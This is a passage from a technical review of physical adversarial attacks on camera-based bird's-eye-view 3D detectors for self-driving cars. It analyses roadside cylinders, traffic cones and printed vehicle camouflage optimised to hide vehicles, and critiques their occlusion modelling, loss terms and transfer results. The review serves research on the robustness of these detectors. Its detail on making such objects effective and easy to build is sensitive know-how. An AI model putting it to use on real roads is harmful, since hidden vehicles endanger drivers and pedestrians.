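| Shape and colour | 0.2097 | 0.1298 |

Colour alone produced 96 per cent of the mAP drop that colour and shape produced together, and shape alone produced 8 per cent. Adding shape to colour lowered mAP by only a further 0.006, which could be chance variation between training runs. A team testing a camera-only detector could probably leave the shape unchanged, which would also make the object much easier to build.

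The result is weaker evidence about shape in general, because no vertex could move more than 10 centimetres. In BEVDet's input, that shifts the outline by at most about 6 pixels at 10 metres and 1.4 pixels at 40 metres. A grey cylinder in front of a grey road also gives the optimiser little contrast to exploit.

The starting shape had a larger effect. Li and colleagues repeated the full optimisation with a cube 0.9 metres wide and a sphere one metre across. Optimising the cube reduced mAP by 64 per cent from its level with the plain cube, compared with 51 per cent for the cylinder and 42 per cent for the sphere. They think the cube did better because its vehicle-like shape makes it easier for the optimiser to create meaningful textures. That is plausible, but the cube was no better than the cylinder at hiding vehicles, with an ASR of 0.611 against 0.613 at an IoU limit of 0.3. The additional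 mAP loss may come from false detections or from other kinds of object.

Shape can also matter more when the goal is to hide the object itself. Cui and colleagues adapted MSF-ADV, an earlier attack that deforms a mesh without changing its texture. They let each vertex of a traffic cone move up to 20 centimetres along each axis, and BEVFormer's average confidence in the cone fell from 0.78 to 0.42. Shape alone can therefore affect a detector that uses only cameras, as BEVFormer does. But like the results for patches on a car, this is weak evidence that an object can hide a vehicle next to it.

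For detectors that also use LiDAR, shape can matter more than colour, because reshaping an object changes the LiDAR measurements too. In Cui and colleagues' tests on BEVFusion, recolouring the cone lowered confidence from 0.44 to 0.37, while reshaping it lowered confidence to 0.24. DeepInteraction also uses LiDAR but evidently still depends heavily on its cameras, since recolouring reduced its confidence from 0.54 to 0.03 and reshaping only to 0.34.

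### Meshes, radiance fields and Gaussians

A mesh is only one way to represent the object. The neural radiance field (NeRF) that Li, Lian and Chen used in *Adv3D* has no triangles, and therefore no sharp edges to smooth. To find a pixel's colour, the renderer follows a line from the camera through that pixel and asks a neural network for the colour c_k and density τ_k at a series of points. It then adds up the colours:

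C = sum over k of T_k × (1 − exp(−τ_k × Δ_k)) × c_k

Δ_k is the distance to the next point, the middle expression is the point's opacity, and T_k is the share of light that gets through all the points in front. If the first point has an opacity of 0.2 and the second 0.9, the first contributes 20 per cent of the pixel's colour and the second 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent. The remaining 8 per cent comes from whatever lies behind. The whole calculation is smooth.

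*Adv3D* represents the car's shape and texture with separate sets of numbers, called latent codes, and the optimiser changes only the texture code. To limit the pattern to one part of the car, such as a door, the network also predicts which part each point belongs to. The renderer then uses the adversarial colours on that part and the original colours everywhere else.

NeRFs look realistic, but they don't define an exact surface that someone could manufacture. *SABER* uses a mesh partly because it gives direct control over the surface. *Adv3D* claims in its abstract that its NeRF beats a mesh baseline, but none of the paper's five tables includes that comparison.

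Realistic rendering matters because the optimiser can exploit details of a simulated image that a real camera would never record. Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ACTIVE*, tested this on camouflage patterns meant to hide a car from YOLOv3, a detector that finds objects in single images. They rendered each pattern first with the software used to optimise it and then in Unreal Engine 4, a realistic game engine. The detector's average precision on an unpainted car was almost 100 per cent. FCA, an earlier pattern optimised with a simple mesh renderer, cut this to 52 per cent in that renderer but only to 92 per cent in the game engine.

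The *ACTIVE* pattern, optimised with a neural network that imitates realistic rendering, scored 1 per cent in its own software and 7 per cent in the game engine. The network was trained on images from that engine, which gave ACTIVE an advantage, and ACTIVE and FCA also use different loss functions. Even so, FCA lost so much of its effect that success in a simple renderer should not count as strong evidence that an attack will work on real roads.

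Gaussian splatting is a newer option that can also reconstruct objects from photographs. The 3D version represents an object as thousands of soft-edged ellipsoids, each with its own position, size, orientation, opacity and colour. The renderer projects them into the image as blurry spots and blends them from front to back, much as a NeRF blends points along a line. The 2D version uses flat discs instead. Each disc faces a definite direction, so discs describe a surface more clearly than ellipsoids do. Cui and colleagues chose discs for this reason, and because the same discs can produce camera images and simulated LiDAR measurements.

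They compared the two versions by reconstructing one traffic cone from 100 computer-generated views and then optimising only its colours. The table shows each detector's average confidence in the cone before and after optimisation, in scenes where the detectors recognised the original cone.

| Detector | Representation | Original cone | Optimised cone | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 2D Gaussians | 0.793 | 0.103 | 87.0% |
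| BEVFormer | 3D Gaussians | 0.754 | 0.305 | 59.5% |
| DeepInteraction | 2D Gaussians | 0.543 | 0.028 | 94.8% |
| DeepInteraction | 3D Gaussians | 0.532 | 0.040 | 92.5% |
| BEVFusion | 2D Gaussians | 0.443 | 0.368 | 17.1% |
| BEVFusion | 3D Gaussians | 0.409 | 0.346 | 15.2% |

The optimised colours matter, since random recolouring with a similar visible effect left BEVFormer's confidence at 0.82. The gap between 2D and 3D Gaussians is large for BEVFormer, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 21 to 34 percentage points. For BEVFusion, the score of the cone made of 2D Gaussians fell by a larger proportion only because it started higher. It ended 0.021 above the score of the 3D version, with an interval from −0.0001 to 0.043, so neither version was clearly better at hiding the cone.

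The BEVFormer gap may not come entirely from the representation. Both versions had the same limit on colour changes, but the 2D version altered the cone's pixels about 21 per cent more on average. The 2D cone also had fewer elements, 15,819 compared with 33,618. Cui and colleagues ran each optimisation once, so their intervals cover differences between scenes but not between runs.

Their blending step also multiplies the object's colour by its opacity twice. A half-transparent pixel gets a quarter of the cone's colour instead of half, which leaves a dark rim around the cone. This could affect the two versions differently if one has more semi-transparent edge than the other.

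## How is occlusion modelled, and how much does it change the result?

Without an extra step, the renderer would draw the cylinder over cars nearer to the camera, as *Adv3D* does with its pasted car.

*SABER*'s rule for placing the cylinder makes such cases likely. Suppose an oncoming car, 4.5 metres long and 1.9 metres wide, is centred 20 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and 4 metres to the left. Its right rear corner is farthest from the ego vehicle, so the cylinder stands behind the car, 22.25 metres ahead and 5.35 metres to the left. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and the car's roof is at 1.6 metres, only about the top 40 centimetres of the cylinder should be visible. A program that ignores occlusion draws the cylinder's full two metres onto the photograph, covering about a fifth of the car's width. The detector then receives an image of a car with a pattern on its side, much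 as in an invasive attack.

### Finding out what stands in front

Li and colleagues handle occlusion with their Realistic Occlusion Processing Module, which uses the annotated boxes that nuScenes already provides instead of building a full 3D model of the scene. The module runs for every camera image and every annotated object.

1. It projects the cylinder's vertices into the image and finds the smallest upright rectangle around them. It does the same with the eight corners of the annotated object's 3D box. If the two rectangles don't overlap, the object can't hide the cylinder.
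2. If they do overlap, the program looks at the scene from above. It computes the convex hull of the camera and the cylinder, the smallest shape without dents that contains both. This is a thin wedge made up of all the lines of sight from the camera to the cylinder. The annotated object counts as an occluder only if its outline on the ground cuts into the wedge.
3. The program gives the occluder's rectangle to SAM2, a segmentation model that marks the pixels belonging to the object in a given box. The result is a mask M, which is 1 on the occluder and 0 elsewhere.
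4. It removes those pixels from the cylinder's own mask m, before blending the cylinder into the photograph:

m ← m × (1 − M)

The view from above contains no height information, so a traffic barrier one metre tall cuts the wedge just as a lorry does. The segmentation mask corrects for this because SAM2's outline of the barrier ends at its top edge, so the upper part of the cylinder stays in the image.

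### Why comparing distances is not enough

*The Meeseeks Mesh* used a simpler test instead of the wedge. It treated a vehicle as an occluder if the nearest corner of the vehicle's box was closer to the camera than the cylinder's nearest vertex. Li and colleagues later replaced this test because it can get the depth order wrong.

For example, suppose the camera is at (0, 0) and the cylinder is at (20, 0), where the coordinates are metres ahead and metres to the left. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide is centred at (19.7, 2.2) and angled at 45 degrees, with one end pointing away from the camera and to the right. Its corners are at about (17.5, 3.2), (18.7, 4.4), (21.9, 1.2) and (20.7, 0.0), and one side comes within 14 centimetres of the cylinder's surface.

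| Measured from the camera | Car | Cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the centre | 19.8 m | 20.0 m |
| Distance to the nearest point | 17.8 m | 19.7 m |
| Distance along the line of sight straight ahead | 20.6 m | 19.7 m |

The car and the cylinder overlap in the image only near the car's corner at (20.7, 0.0), where the cylinder is in front. But the car is nearer by both of the usual measures, so a distance test would treat it as hiding the cylinder. The test would erase about half of the cylinder's width, even though a real camera would record the pattern there.

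The wedge test handles this case correctly because the wedge ends at the far side of the cylinder, 14 centimetres short of the car. The car therefore doesn't intersect the wedge, and the whole cylinder stays in the image.

One decision per object is enough to settle whether the cylinder or the vehicle is in front. Seen from above, the cylinder is a circle and the vehicle's box is a rectangle. Both shapes are convex, so if they don't overlap, some straight line separates them. A line of sight can cross that line only once, so the shape on the camera's side comes first along every line of sight that meets both.

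Distance doesn't reliably show whether a car or a cylinder is in front, because cars are long and a car's nearest corner may be metres away from the part next to the cylinder. With two identical upright cylinders, the separating line can run exactly halfway between them, so the nearer one is always in front. The program can therefore sort several cylinders by distance and paint the farthest first, a method known as the painter's algorithm.

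The plain grey cylinder involves no optimisation, so it allows a clean comparison of the two tests. With the plain cylinders in place, BEVDet's mAP was 0.2625 without occlusion handling (in both versions of the paper), 0.2797 with the distance test and 0.2754 with the wedge test. The distance test raised the score by 0.017 and the wedge test by 0.013, which fits the example, where the distance test hides too much. BEVDet4D and BEVFormer show the same pattern.

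### What happens to the attack's success

The table shows Li and colleagues' results with and without the final module. ASR uses an IoU threshold of 0.3. The mAP columns show the relative drop in mAP when the optimised object replaces the plain one. GeoBEV is a camera-only detector trained with LiDAR data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the retrained BEVDet partly on adversarial images.

| Detector and object | ASR without occlusion | ASR with occlusion | mAP drop without | mAP drop with |
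|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, cylinder | 0.613 | 0.454 | 51% | 42% |
| BEVDet4D, cylinder | 0.530 | 0.438 | 44% | 36% |
| BEVFormer, cylinder | 0.405 | 0.245 | 51% | 40% |
| GeoBEV, cylinder | 0.704 | 0.447 | 56% | 42% |
| Retrained BEVDet, cylinder | 0.511 | 0.346 | 38% | 30% |
| BEVDet, cube | 0.611 | 0.322 | 64% | 50% |
| BEVDet, sphere | 0.565 | 0.310 | 42% | 31% |

The attack still works in every row, but ignoring occlusion makes it look considerably stronger. Without the occlusion module, success rates are 21 to 90 per cent higher and the drops in mAP are 20 to 39 per cent larger.

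Testing without occlusion exaggerates severe failures, in which a vehicle gets no reasonable box at all, more than it exaggerates small shifts in a box's position. The severe failures matter most for safety. For BEVFormer, the occlusion module reduces the attack success rate by 40 per cent at an IoU threshold of 0.3 but by only 25 per cent at 0.7, where a slightly shifted box already counts as a miss. BEVDet and BEVDet4D show a smaller difference in the same direction.

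Ignoring occlusion also obscures differences between shapes. Without the occlusion module, the cube and the cylinder seem equally good at hiding vehicles from the detector, but with it the cylinder is clearly better. Height is a likely reason. The cylinder sticks out above most cars, but a car in front can completely block the cube or the sphere, which are only about half as tall. The cube causes a larger drop in mAP than the cylinder with or without the module.

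The sphere's results probably come from the older, distance-based occlusion test, which tends to hide too much of the object. They are identical to the last digit in both versions of the paper, even though the test changed between versions.

Plain cylinders lowered BEVFormer's mAP by 0.030 without the occlusion module and by 0.018 with it, so about two-fifths of the apparent damage came from drawing cylinders over objects that should have hidden them. Subtracting the plain cylinder's result doesn't remove this error, because the optimised cylinder's pattern is also visible where it should be hidden.

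Modelling occlusion reverses one of the paper's comparisons. Li and colleagues compared their cylinder with UAP, an invasive attack that puts a flat patch on the nearest vehicle in each view. They turned the occlusion module off for this test, reasoning that little can hide a patch on the nearest vehicle. With the module off, the cylinder has a higher ASR than the patch at IoU limits of 0.3 (0.613 against 0.514) and 0.5. With the module on, the cylinder's ASR at 0.3 is 0.454, and the patch has the higher ASR at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The two attacks have different targets, so neither ranking is firm, but the claim that the cylinder is stronger depends on letting it show through other vehicles.

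The module was also off in *SABER*'s tests of transfer between detectors and in its simulated test of the printable texture, so those results probably overstate the attack too.

### How far to trust the comparison

The reported effect of occlusion on BEVDet4D's ASR reversed between the two versions of the paper. In *The Meeseeks Mesh*, the first version, ASR rose from 0.321 to 0.441 with occlusion modelled, even though occlusion hides parts of the pattern. In the final paper, it fell from 0.530 to 0.438. BEVDet4D's NDS and mAP without occlusion are identical in both versions, which suggests that only the way of counting detections changed. The first version counted a matching box as a detection regardless of the category the detector gave it, and the final paper's definition no longer mentions this.

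The mAP results are therefore a better guide. In the first version, the optimised pattern lowered BEVDet4D's mAP by 44 per cent without occlusion and by 36 per cent with it, and the figures in the final version are almost the same. For the other two detectors, the direction of the effect is also the same in both versions.

*SABER* places its cylinders at the same corner of every vehicle, so some of them are hidden and can do little. This lowers the average over all vehicles even if the visible cylinders work as well as before. The figures with occlusion estimate how well objects placed by this rule would work in real traffic. To estimate the worst case, a tester would need separate results for vehicles with a cylinder in full view, which the overall ASR doesn't provide.

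### What the module leaves out

Only annotated objects can hide the cylinder. nuScenes has boxes for objects such as vehicles, pedestrians, barriers and traffic cones, but usually not for walls, lamp posts or hedges. If a lamp post stands between the camera and the cylinder, the program paints the cylinder over it. The module therefore leaves some of the excess it is meant to remove, most likely on streets with many trees and posts. Comparing the cylinder with the recorded LiDAR points would catch many of these cases, since LiDAR measures the distance to unlabelled objects too.

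The module can also hide too much of the cylinder. SAM2's outline of a car normally includes the windows, so the module removes parts of the cylinder that a camera could see through the glass.

Shadows and reflections are still missing, and *The Meeseeks Mesh* acknowledges that differences in lighting or rendering may explain why even the plain object shifts some predictions. The final paper treats the drop from the unmodified scene to the scene with a plain object as a measure of ordinary occlusion, but some of that drop may be the detector's reaction to an object that looks pasted in.

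*AdvMTO*, the traffic-cone attack, models occlusion in the LiDAR data but not in the camera images. Cui and colleagues paint the cone into the images without checking whether anything stands in front of it, but they discard simulated LiDAR points on the cone that lie more than 10 centimetres behind the nearest recorded point in the same direction. A cone behind a parked car would then appear in the images but not in the LiDAR data, a combination that no real cone could produce.

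Ignoring occlusion should rarely matter in the current frame, because the cone is 6.5 metres ahead and little fits in between. It is a bigger concern in the earlier frames, and BEVFormer's history in these tests spans 17 to 22 of them, or roughly eight to ten seconds. If the ego vehicle is driving at 36 km/h, 15 metres behind another car, then two seconds earlier the cone was 26.5 metres away, hidden behind the other car, but the program paints it over that car's rear. The other car would also have had to drive through the cone to reach its current position.

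The original and recoloured cones appear in the same impossible places, so comparing them still isolates the effect of the colours. But the missing check could distort the estimate of how much the earlier frames contribute, because BEVFormer's memory may contain views of the cone that no camera could have recorded.

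## What exactly is the object optimised to do?

The choice of loss decides what kind of failure the object causes. Li and colleagues give their cylinder three goals: make the detector less confident about the vehicle, put the vehicle's box in the wrong place, and make the BEV features differ from those of the original scene. The optimiser searches for the vertices and texture that minimise

L = L_cls + α × L_loc + β × L_sim

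L_cls is the confidence term, L_loc the box term and L_sim the feature term. The weights α and β are both 10.

This objective doesn't penalise conspicuous patterns. Li and colleagues' general formula for attacks on 3D detectors includes a penalty for changing the images too much, but they leave it out here. The main limit is that each vertex can move at most 10 centimetres.

### Lowering the confidence

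The first term adds up the detector's confidence over the cells that the target occupies:

L_cls = sum over all cells of (confidence × R)

R is 1 in the cells that the vehicle's annotated box covers and 0 elsewhere. BEVDet's detection head gives each cell a confidence that a vehicle is centred there and predicts boxes where that confidence peaks. The cells are 0.8 metres wide, so an ordinary car covers about 13. The invented map below has a smaller vehicle, 1.6 metres wide and 2.4 metres long, which covers the six cells in columns B and C. Each entry gives the confidence with the plain cylinder and then with the patterned one.

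| | A | B (vehicle) | C (vehicle) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
| Middle | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.30 → 0.15 | 0.80 → 0.25 | 0.10 → 0.35 |
| Near | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.05 → 0.10 |

The term is 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.70 with the plain cylinder and 0.70 with the patterned one. Columns A and D add nothing because R is zero there.

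The loss has fallen by more than half, but the detector may still find the vehicle. The highest confidence is now in column D, just outside the region the loss term covers. If the predicted box moves with it, the box is 0.8 metres too far to the side and its IoU with the true box is 0.33. That counts as a detection at an IoU threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5.

The sum can also fall while the peak stays the same. If the pattern lowered the five weaker vehicle cells to 0.02 each and left the peak at 0.80, the confidence term would drop to 0.90, but the detector's confidence in the vehicle would not change. The term is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for hiding a vehicle.

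BEVFormer's detection head produces a list of candidate boxes, each with its own confidence, rather than a map of confidences, so the sum presumably covers the candidates near the target. *The Meeseeks Mesh* calls the map a heatmap and the final paper uses the broader word "confidence", but neither explains how the sum works for BEVFormer.

### Moving the box and changing the features

The box term is the negative of the total error in the predicted box:

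L_loc = −|B̂ − B|

B is the true box and B̂ the predicted one. Each consists of seven numbers: three for the position of the centre, three for the size and one for the heading. The bars mean the sum of the seven absolute differences. If the predicted box is 0.3 metres too far forward and otherwise correct, the term is −0.3. If the pattern makes the box 1.5 metres too far forward and 0.2 metres too long, the term falls to −1.7.

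All seven errors have equal weight, so a metre of error in height lowers the loss as much as a metre on the ground, although the nuScenes matching rule ignores height. The term also has no lower limit, so the loss keeps falling as the box moves away, long after it has stopped counting as a detection.

The feature term compares the whole BEV map of the altered scene, F_adv, with that of the original photographs, F_raw:

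L_sim = (F_adv · F_raw) / (‖F_adv‖ × ‖F_raw‖)

This is the cosine similarity, which treats each map as one long list of numbers. It is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, 0 if the lists are orthogonal, and −1 if one is a negative multiple of the other.

Li and colleagues want this term to cause false detections away from the target vehicles, but its formula doesn't involve boxes or single out any part of the map. Any change to the features lowers the loss, including changes that don't affect the detection head's output.

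A local change also has little effect on a similarity computed over the whole map. Suppose every cell's features have the same magnitude, and the cylinder changes 5 per cent of the cells so much that they no longer resemble the originals at all. The similarity falls only from 1 to 0.95. Even with a weight of 10, this lowers the loss by 0.5, half as much as the single vehicle in the confidence example.

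### How much each term adds

Li and colleagues tested the terms on BEVDet by adding them one at a time, without handling occlusion.

| Terms in the loss | mAP | Further drop | Share of total drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain cylinder) | 0.2625 | | |
| Confidence | 0.1506 | 0.1119 | 84% |
| Confidence and box | 0.1311 | 0.0195 | 15% |
| Confidence, box and features | 0.1298 | 0.0013 | 1% |

Adding the feature term lowers mAP by only 0.0013. Li and colleagues conclude that this last step confirms the term's effectiveness and justifies including it. A difference this small can't support that conclusion without repeated training runs, and they report only one result for each combination. Even a larger drop in mAP would not show that the term causes false detections, because missed vehicles also lower mAP. Counting the false boxes with and without the term would test directly whether it does.

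The feature loss may have benefits that this test could not detect. Li and colleagues present it as a source of robustness and expect it to keep the attack working across viewpoints and distances. The test gives one average for one detector, attacked with a cylinder optimised on that same detector. The benefits might be clearer on BEVFormer or in a transfer attack.

The 15 per cent figure may also understate the effect of the box term. Li and colleagues always added it after the confidence term, so any damage that either term could have done alone was counted towards the confidence term. And mAP is insensitive to small shifts and rotations of a box, which would affect success rates at a strict IoU threshold.

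The weights are also in some doubt. *The Meeseeks Mesh* gives α and β as 1 instead of 10, yet it reports the same BEVDet result without occlusion, an mAP of 0.1298. Changing both weights tenfold and repeating the optimisation would almost certainly change the fourth decimal place, so one of the papers probably misstates the weights. At a weight of 1, the feature term in the 5 per cent example would lower the loss by only 0.05, so its small contribution would be unsurprising.

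### Erasing a vehicle from the map

A loss on BEV features can work much better when it pushes the features toward a specific target. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed BEVCA, a camouflage that makes the features look as if the vehicle were absent. The attack is invasive because the pattern covers the target vehicle, an Audi e-tron. They optimised the pattern entirely in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and later printed it for a real car.

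The simulator matters because it can show the same scene twice, once with the Audi and once without it. The method has five steps.

1. The program renders the camouflaged Audi into the images of all six cameras. A neural network then adjusts its appearance to the surroundings, for example to shadows and fog.
2. BEVFormer-base computes one BEV map from these images, B_adv, and another from the matching images without the Audi, B_no.
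3. The program takes the absolute difference between the two maps, |B_adv − B_no|. Everything else in the scene is the same, so the difference reflects the Audi's effect on the features.
4. A mask keeps only the cells around the Audi. If the Audi is at distance r₀ and angle θ₀ from the ego vehicle, the mask keeps every cell with a distance within 15 metres of r₀ and an angle within 15 degrees of θ₀.
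5. The loss is the average difference inside the mask. The optimiser changes the paint to lower it.

A single cell might have three features. With the Audi present they are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, and without it they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The absolute differences are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so their average is 0.33. If new paint changed the first feature to 0.3 with the Audi present, the average would fall to 0.13, and the cell would look more like empty road.

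If the difference reached zero across the whole map, the detection head would receive the same input as for the empty scene and would predict no box for the Audi. The *SABER* feature term instead pushes the features away from those of the original scene, but not toward any particular target, and many of the maps it could reach would still contain the vehicle.

The mask's shape makes sense because a camera image leaves distance uncertain, so an object's features spread more along the line of sight than sideways. For an Audi 20 metres away, the mask runs from 5 to 35 metres. Lyu and colleagues chose 15 metres and 15 degrees for the mask because, of the values they tried, these gave the strongest attack on BEVFormer-base.

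### Why the mask makes such a difference

Lyu and colleagues compared the masked loss with four others, all optimised on BEVFormer-base. The table gives the two detectors' average precision (AP) for the Audi, matched by centre distance. Lift, Splat, Shoot is used here as a segmentation model, which marks the map cells a vehicle occupies. Its score is the IoU between the marked and true areas. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

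| What the loss uses | BEVFormer-base (white-box) | BEVFormer-small (transfer) | Lift, Splat, Shoot (transfer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paint, no attack | 0.618 | 0.721 | 0.509 |
| Detection scores | 0.564 | 0.683 | 0.450 |
| Image features | 0.392 | 0.564 | 0.380 |
| Features in the detection head | 0.471 | 0.603 | 0.367 |
| BEV features, whole map | 0.612 | 0.704 | 0.498 |
| BEV features, masked | 0.191 | 0.285 | 0.253 |

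Optimising the object with the masked BEV loss lowers AP by 69 per cent on the model used for the optimisation and by 60 per cent on BEVFormer-small, but the loss barely works without the mask. Lyu and colleagues explain that the vehicle fills only about 3 per cent of the map, so changes elsewhere overwhelm the useful gradient.

The 3 per cent figure probably refers to the masked region. BEVFormer's map is about 102 metres on each side, or roughly 10,500 square metres. When the Audi is 20 metres away, the mask covers 5π × 20 ≈ 314 square metres, which is 3 per cent of the map. The car itself covers only about 9 square metres, less than 0.1 per cent of the map, so the figure can't refer to the car.

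A small share of the map is also only a partial explanation. If the paint had no effect on the other 97 per cent, the differences there would be constant and would contribute nothing to the gradient. They interfere with the optimisation only if the paint changes them too, in ways that have little to do with hiding the car. This is plausible for BEVFormer, because its layers mix information between cells. It could also explain why the loss on image features works fairly well even though the Audi, seen side-on at 20 metres, fills less than half a per cent of the pixels in the six images. The paint mostly affects the image features nearby.

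The smoothness penalty offers another possible explanation. Lyu and colleagues add a second term to every loss, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels of the texture:

L_total = L_adv + 1000 × L_tv

Lyu and colleagues found that the smoothness penalty strengthens the masked attack, especially at long range, where fine detail blurs. They report tuning the penalty's weight for the masked loss but describe no separate tuning for the other losses. When the loss is averaged over the whole map, the region around the Audi counts for about one thirtieth as much, while the penalty keeps its full weight. The optimiser may therefore have produced a smooth texture with little effect on the detector. A fairer comparison would use the best penalty weight for each loss.

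The detection-score loss was probably poorly tuned as well. Optimising directly against BEVFormer-base's own scores gave an AP of 0.564, while the earlier ACTIVE camouflage, made to fool single-image detectors and without any access to BEVFormer-base, gave 0.559. An attack designed for one detector should normally lower its AP more than a pattern made for another.

### Does the camouflage work on other models?

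Lyu and colleagues tested the finished camouflage on four other detectors and three segmentation models. The "best earlier pattern" in the table is the strongest of six published attacks. For BEVFormer-base this is ACTIVE, and for all the other models it is CNCA, another camouflage aimed at single-image detectors. The last two columns give the relative drop BEVCA causes compared with normal paint, first for models fine-tuned on simulator images and then for the original models.

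| Model | Normal paint | Best earlier pattern | BEVCA | Drop, fine-tuned | Drop, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base (white-box) | 0.618 | 0.559 | 0.191 | 69% | 74% |
| BEVFormer-small | 0.721 | 0.626 | 0.285 | 60% | 61% |
| BEVFormer-tiny | 0.514 | 0.404 | 0.381 | 26% | 35% |
| BEVFormer-base-seg-det | 0.750 | 0.634 | 0.329 | 56% | 54% |
| BEVFormer-small-seg-det | 0.634 | 0.523 | 0.331 | 48% | 49% |
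| Lift, Splat, Shoot (segmentation) | 0.509 | 0.306 | 0.253 | 50% | 41% |
| Cross View Transformer (segmentation) | 0.609 | 0.401 | 0.307 | 50% | 72% |
| SinBEVT (segmentation) | 0.570 | 0.360 | 0.273 | 52% | 55% |

All the detectors are versions of BEVFormer, so these detection results provide little evidence about transfer to a different design. The segmentation results are better evidence because those models build their maps in other ways. Lift, Splat, Shoot, for example, spreads image features out by estimated depth.

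Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned every model in the main test on the same 500 simulator samples, because models trained on nuScenes did poorly in CARLA. The original BEVFormer-base scored only 0.309 on normal paint. Training on the same images could make the models more alike, or make them depend on the normal appearance of this particular Audi. Either would make the camouflage look more transferable than it is. But the relative drops are about as large on the original models, so fine-tuning probably doesn't explain the result, although the original models' low starting scores make those drops less informative.

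The comparison with earlier attacks is much less fair, because Lyu and colleagues used the published textures without optimising them again for BEV models or for their own scenes. In the transfer tests, the detectors' AP under BEVCA is on average 36 per cent lower than under the best earlier pattern, but the gap ranges from 54 per cent for BEVFormer-small to 6 per cent for BEVFormer-tiny. These results show that old patterns don't transfer well to most of these detectors, but they can't show that a BEV loss would beat the older methods if they had the same target.

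Older patterns already produce most of BEVCA's drop in segmentation scores. CNCA lowers the score of Lift, Splat, Shoot by 0.203, compared with 0.256 for BEVCA, and achieves about 70 per cent of BEVCA's drop on the other two segmentation models. Much of the apparent transfer could therefore come from something both patterns share, such as making the Audi look unlike an ordinary car. A random pattern with similar colours would have been a useful control.

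The attack's strength also varies greatly with the Audi's position. In a separate test, Lyu and colleagues placed the car at four distances and six angles around the ego vehicle, with 40 samples for each combination. BEVFormer-base's AP averaged 0.253, but at 180 degrees it was 0.641 with the Audi 15 metres away and 0.001 at 40 metres. Lyu and colleagues give no matching scores for normal paint, so some of this variation may reflect how hard the Audi is to detect in each place.

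### Do the two studies agree?

Both studies find that a feature loss over the whole map does little. Li and colleagues gained 0.0013 in mAP by adding one to an attack that already worked, and Lyu and colleagues lowered AP by 0.006 using one as the only attack loss. This agreement is fairly weak evidence, because the losses have opposite aims. The cylinder's loss makes the features less like those of the original scene, while the camouflage's loss makes them more like those of a scene without the vehicle. The dilution problem could affect both, but neither study tested the other's loss.

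The results for confidence losses conflict. Lowering confidence accounts for 84 per cent of the cylinder's effect on BEVDet, whereas the detection-score loss did little for the camouflage on BEVFormer-base. The choice of detector is unlikely to be the whole reason. The full *SABER* objective, which includes the confidence term, halved BEVFormer's mAP when the program ignored occlusion. The adversarial car in *Adv3D*, optimised only to lower confidence, cut BEVFormer-Base's mAP by 43 per cent, although the plain car caused some of that drop. Confidence losses can evidently work against BEVFormer, which again suggests that the tuning in Lyu and colleagues' comparison affected the result.

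The test data differ too. Li and colleagues used real photographs of many kinds of vehicle and measured mAP over ten object classes, while Lyu and colleagues used simulated images and scored a single model of car.

The masked loss may not work as well for a roadside object. BEVCA changes the Audi's paint, so it can remove the visual cues that the detector uses to place the car on its map. To erase a vehicle, a pattern on a cylinder would have to cancel the features produced by the vehicle's unaltered pixels, which is probably much harder.

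Copying BEVCA's loss would also require images of the same scene without the target vehicle. nuScenes recorded each moment only once, so a researcher would have to edit the vehicle out of the images or move the whole test to a simulator. A simpler experiment would keep the *SABER* feature term but apply it only to the cells around each target, whose position is already given by the annotated boxes. The result would show whether the term is so weak because of dilution.

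## How is an object optimised against a detector that remembers earlier frames?

A detector with a BEV memory bases each prediction partly on frames it has already processed. If an attack changes only the newest frame, the memory still holds evidence of the target from earlier ones. A real object at the roadside also appears in those earlier frames, so it can weaken the evidence as the memory builds up. The optimisation therefore has to render the object in every frame of the history, and it can also backpropagate through those frames to improve the object's colours.

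In *AdvMTO*, the most detailed study of this problem, Cui and colleagues hide the traffic cone itself rather than a neighbouring vehicle, so their results are only indirect evidence about hiding a car.

### How clean earlier frames protect a detector

Suppose a simplified detector stores its evidence of a cone as a single number. At each frame, it averages that number with the evidence in the new images, and it reports a cone if the result is above 0.5. An ordinary cone gives evidence of 1.0 in every frame, and an adversarial cone gives 0.2. After many ordinary frames, the stored number is 1.0. If an attacker alters only the next frame, the number falls to 0.6 and the detector still finds the cone. A second altered frame lowers it to 0.4, and the detector misses the cone.

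Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, tested both situations. To change either the predicted category or the predicted box, they added faint noise to the images or pasted patches over the targets. They altered only the current frame for BEVDet4D and BEVDepth4D, which each use one earlier frame, and every frame for BEVFormer. The scores under attack are averages over these attacks at several strengths.

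| Detector | Earlier frames | Clean NDS | NDS under attack | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | None | 0.3770 | 0.1069 | 0.0634 |
| BEVDet4D | Clean | 0.4570 | 0.1586 | 0.0770 |
| BEVDepth | None | 0.4057 | 0.1493 | 0.0923 |
| BEVDepth4D | Clean | 0.4844 | 0.2144 | 0.1211 |
| BEVFormer-Small | None | 0.2623 | 0.1315 | 0.0567 |
| BEVFormer-Small | Attacked | 0.4786 | 0.1593 | 0.1007 |
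| BEVFormer-Base | None | 0.4128 | 0.1585 | 0.0833 |
| BEVFormer-Base | Attacked | 0.5176 | 0.1445 | 0.0846 |

With a clean earlier frame, the NDS under attack is 0.052 higher for BEVDet and 0.065 higher for BEVDepth. Xie and colleagues conclude that clean temporal information significantly reduces the effect of an attack. But the earlier frame also raises NDS by about 0.08 without an attack, so much of the difference may come from a better detector.

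The gain in mAP is also small. mAP makes up half of NDS, but its gain accounts for only 13 per cent of the NDS gain for BEVDet and 22 per cent for BEVDepth. The rest comes from better boxes around objects the detector found anyway, probably from better speed estimates, which benefit most from an earlier frame. The results are therefore fairly weak evidence that one clean frame stops a detector from losing objects.

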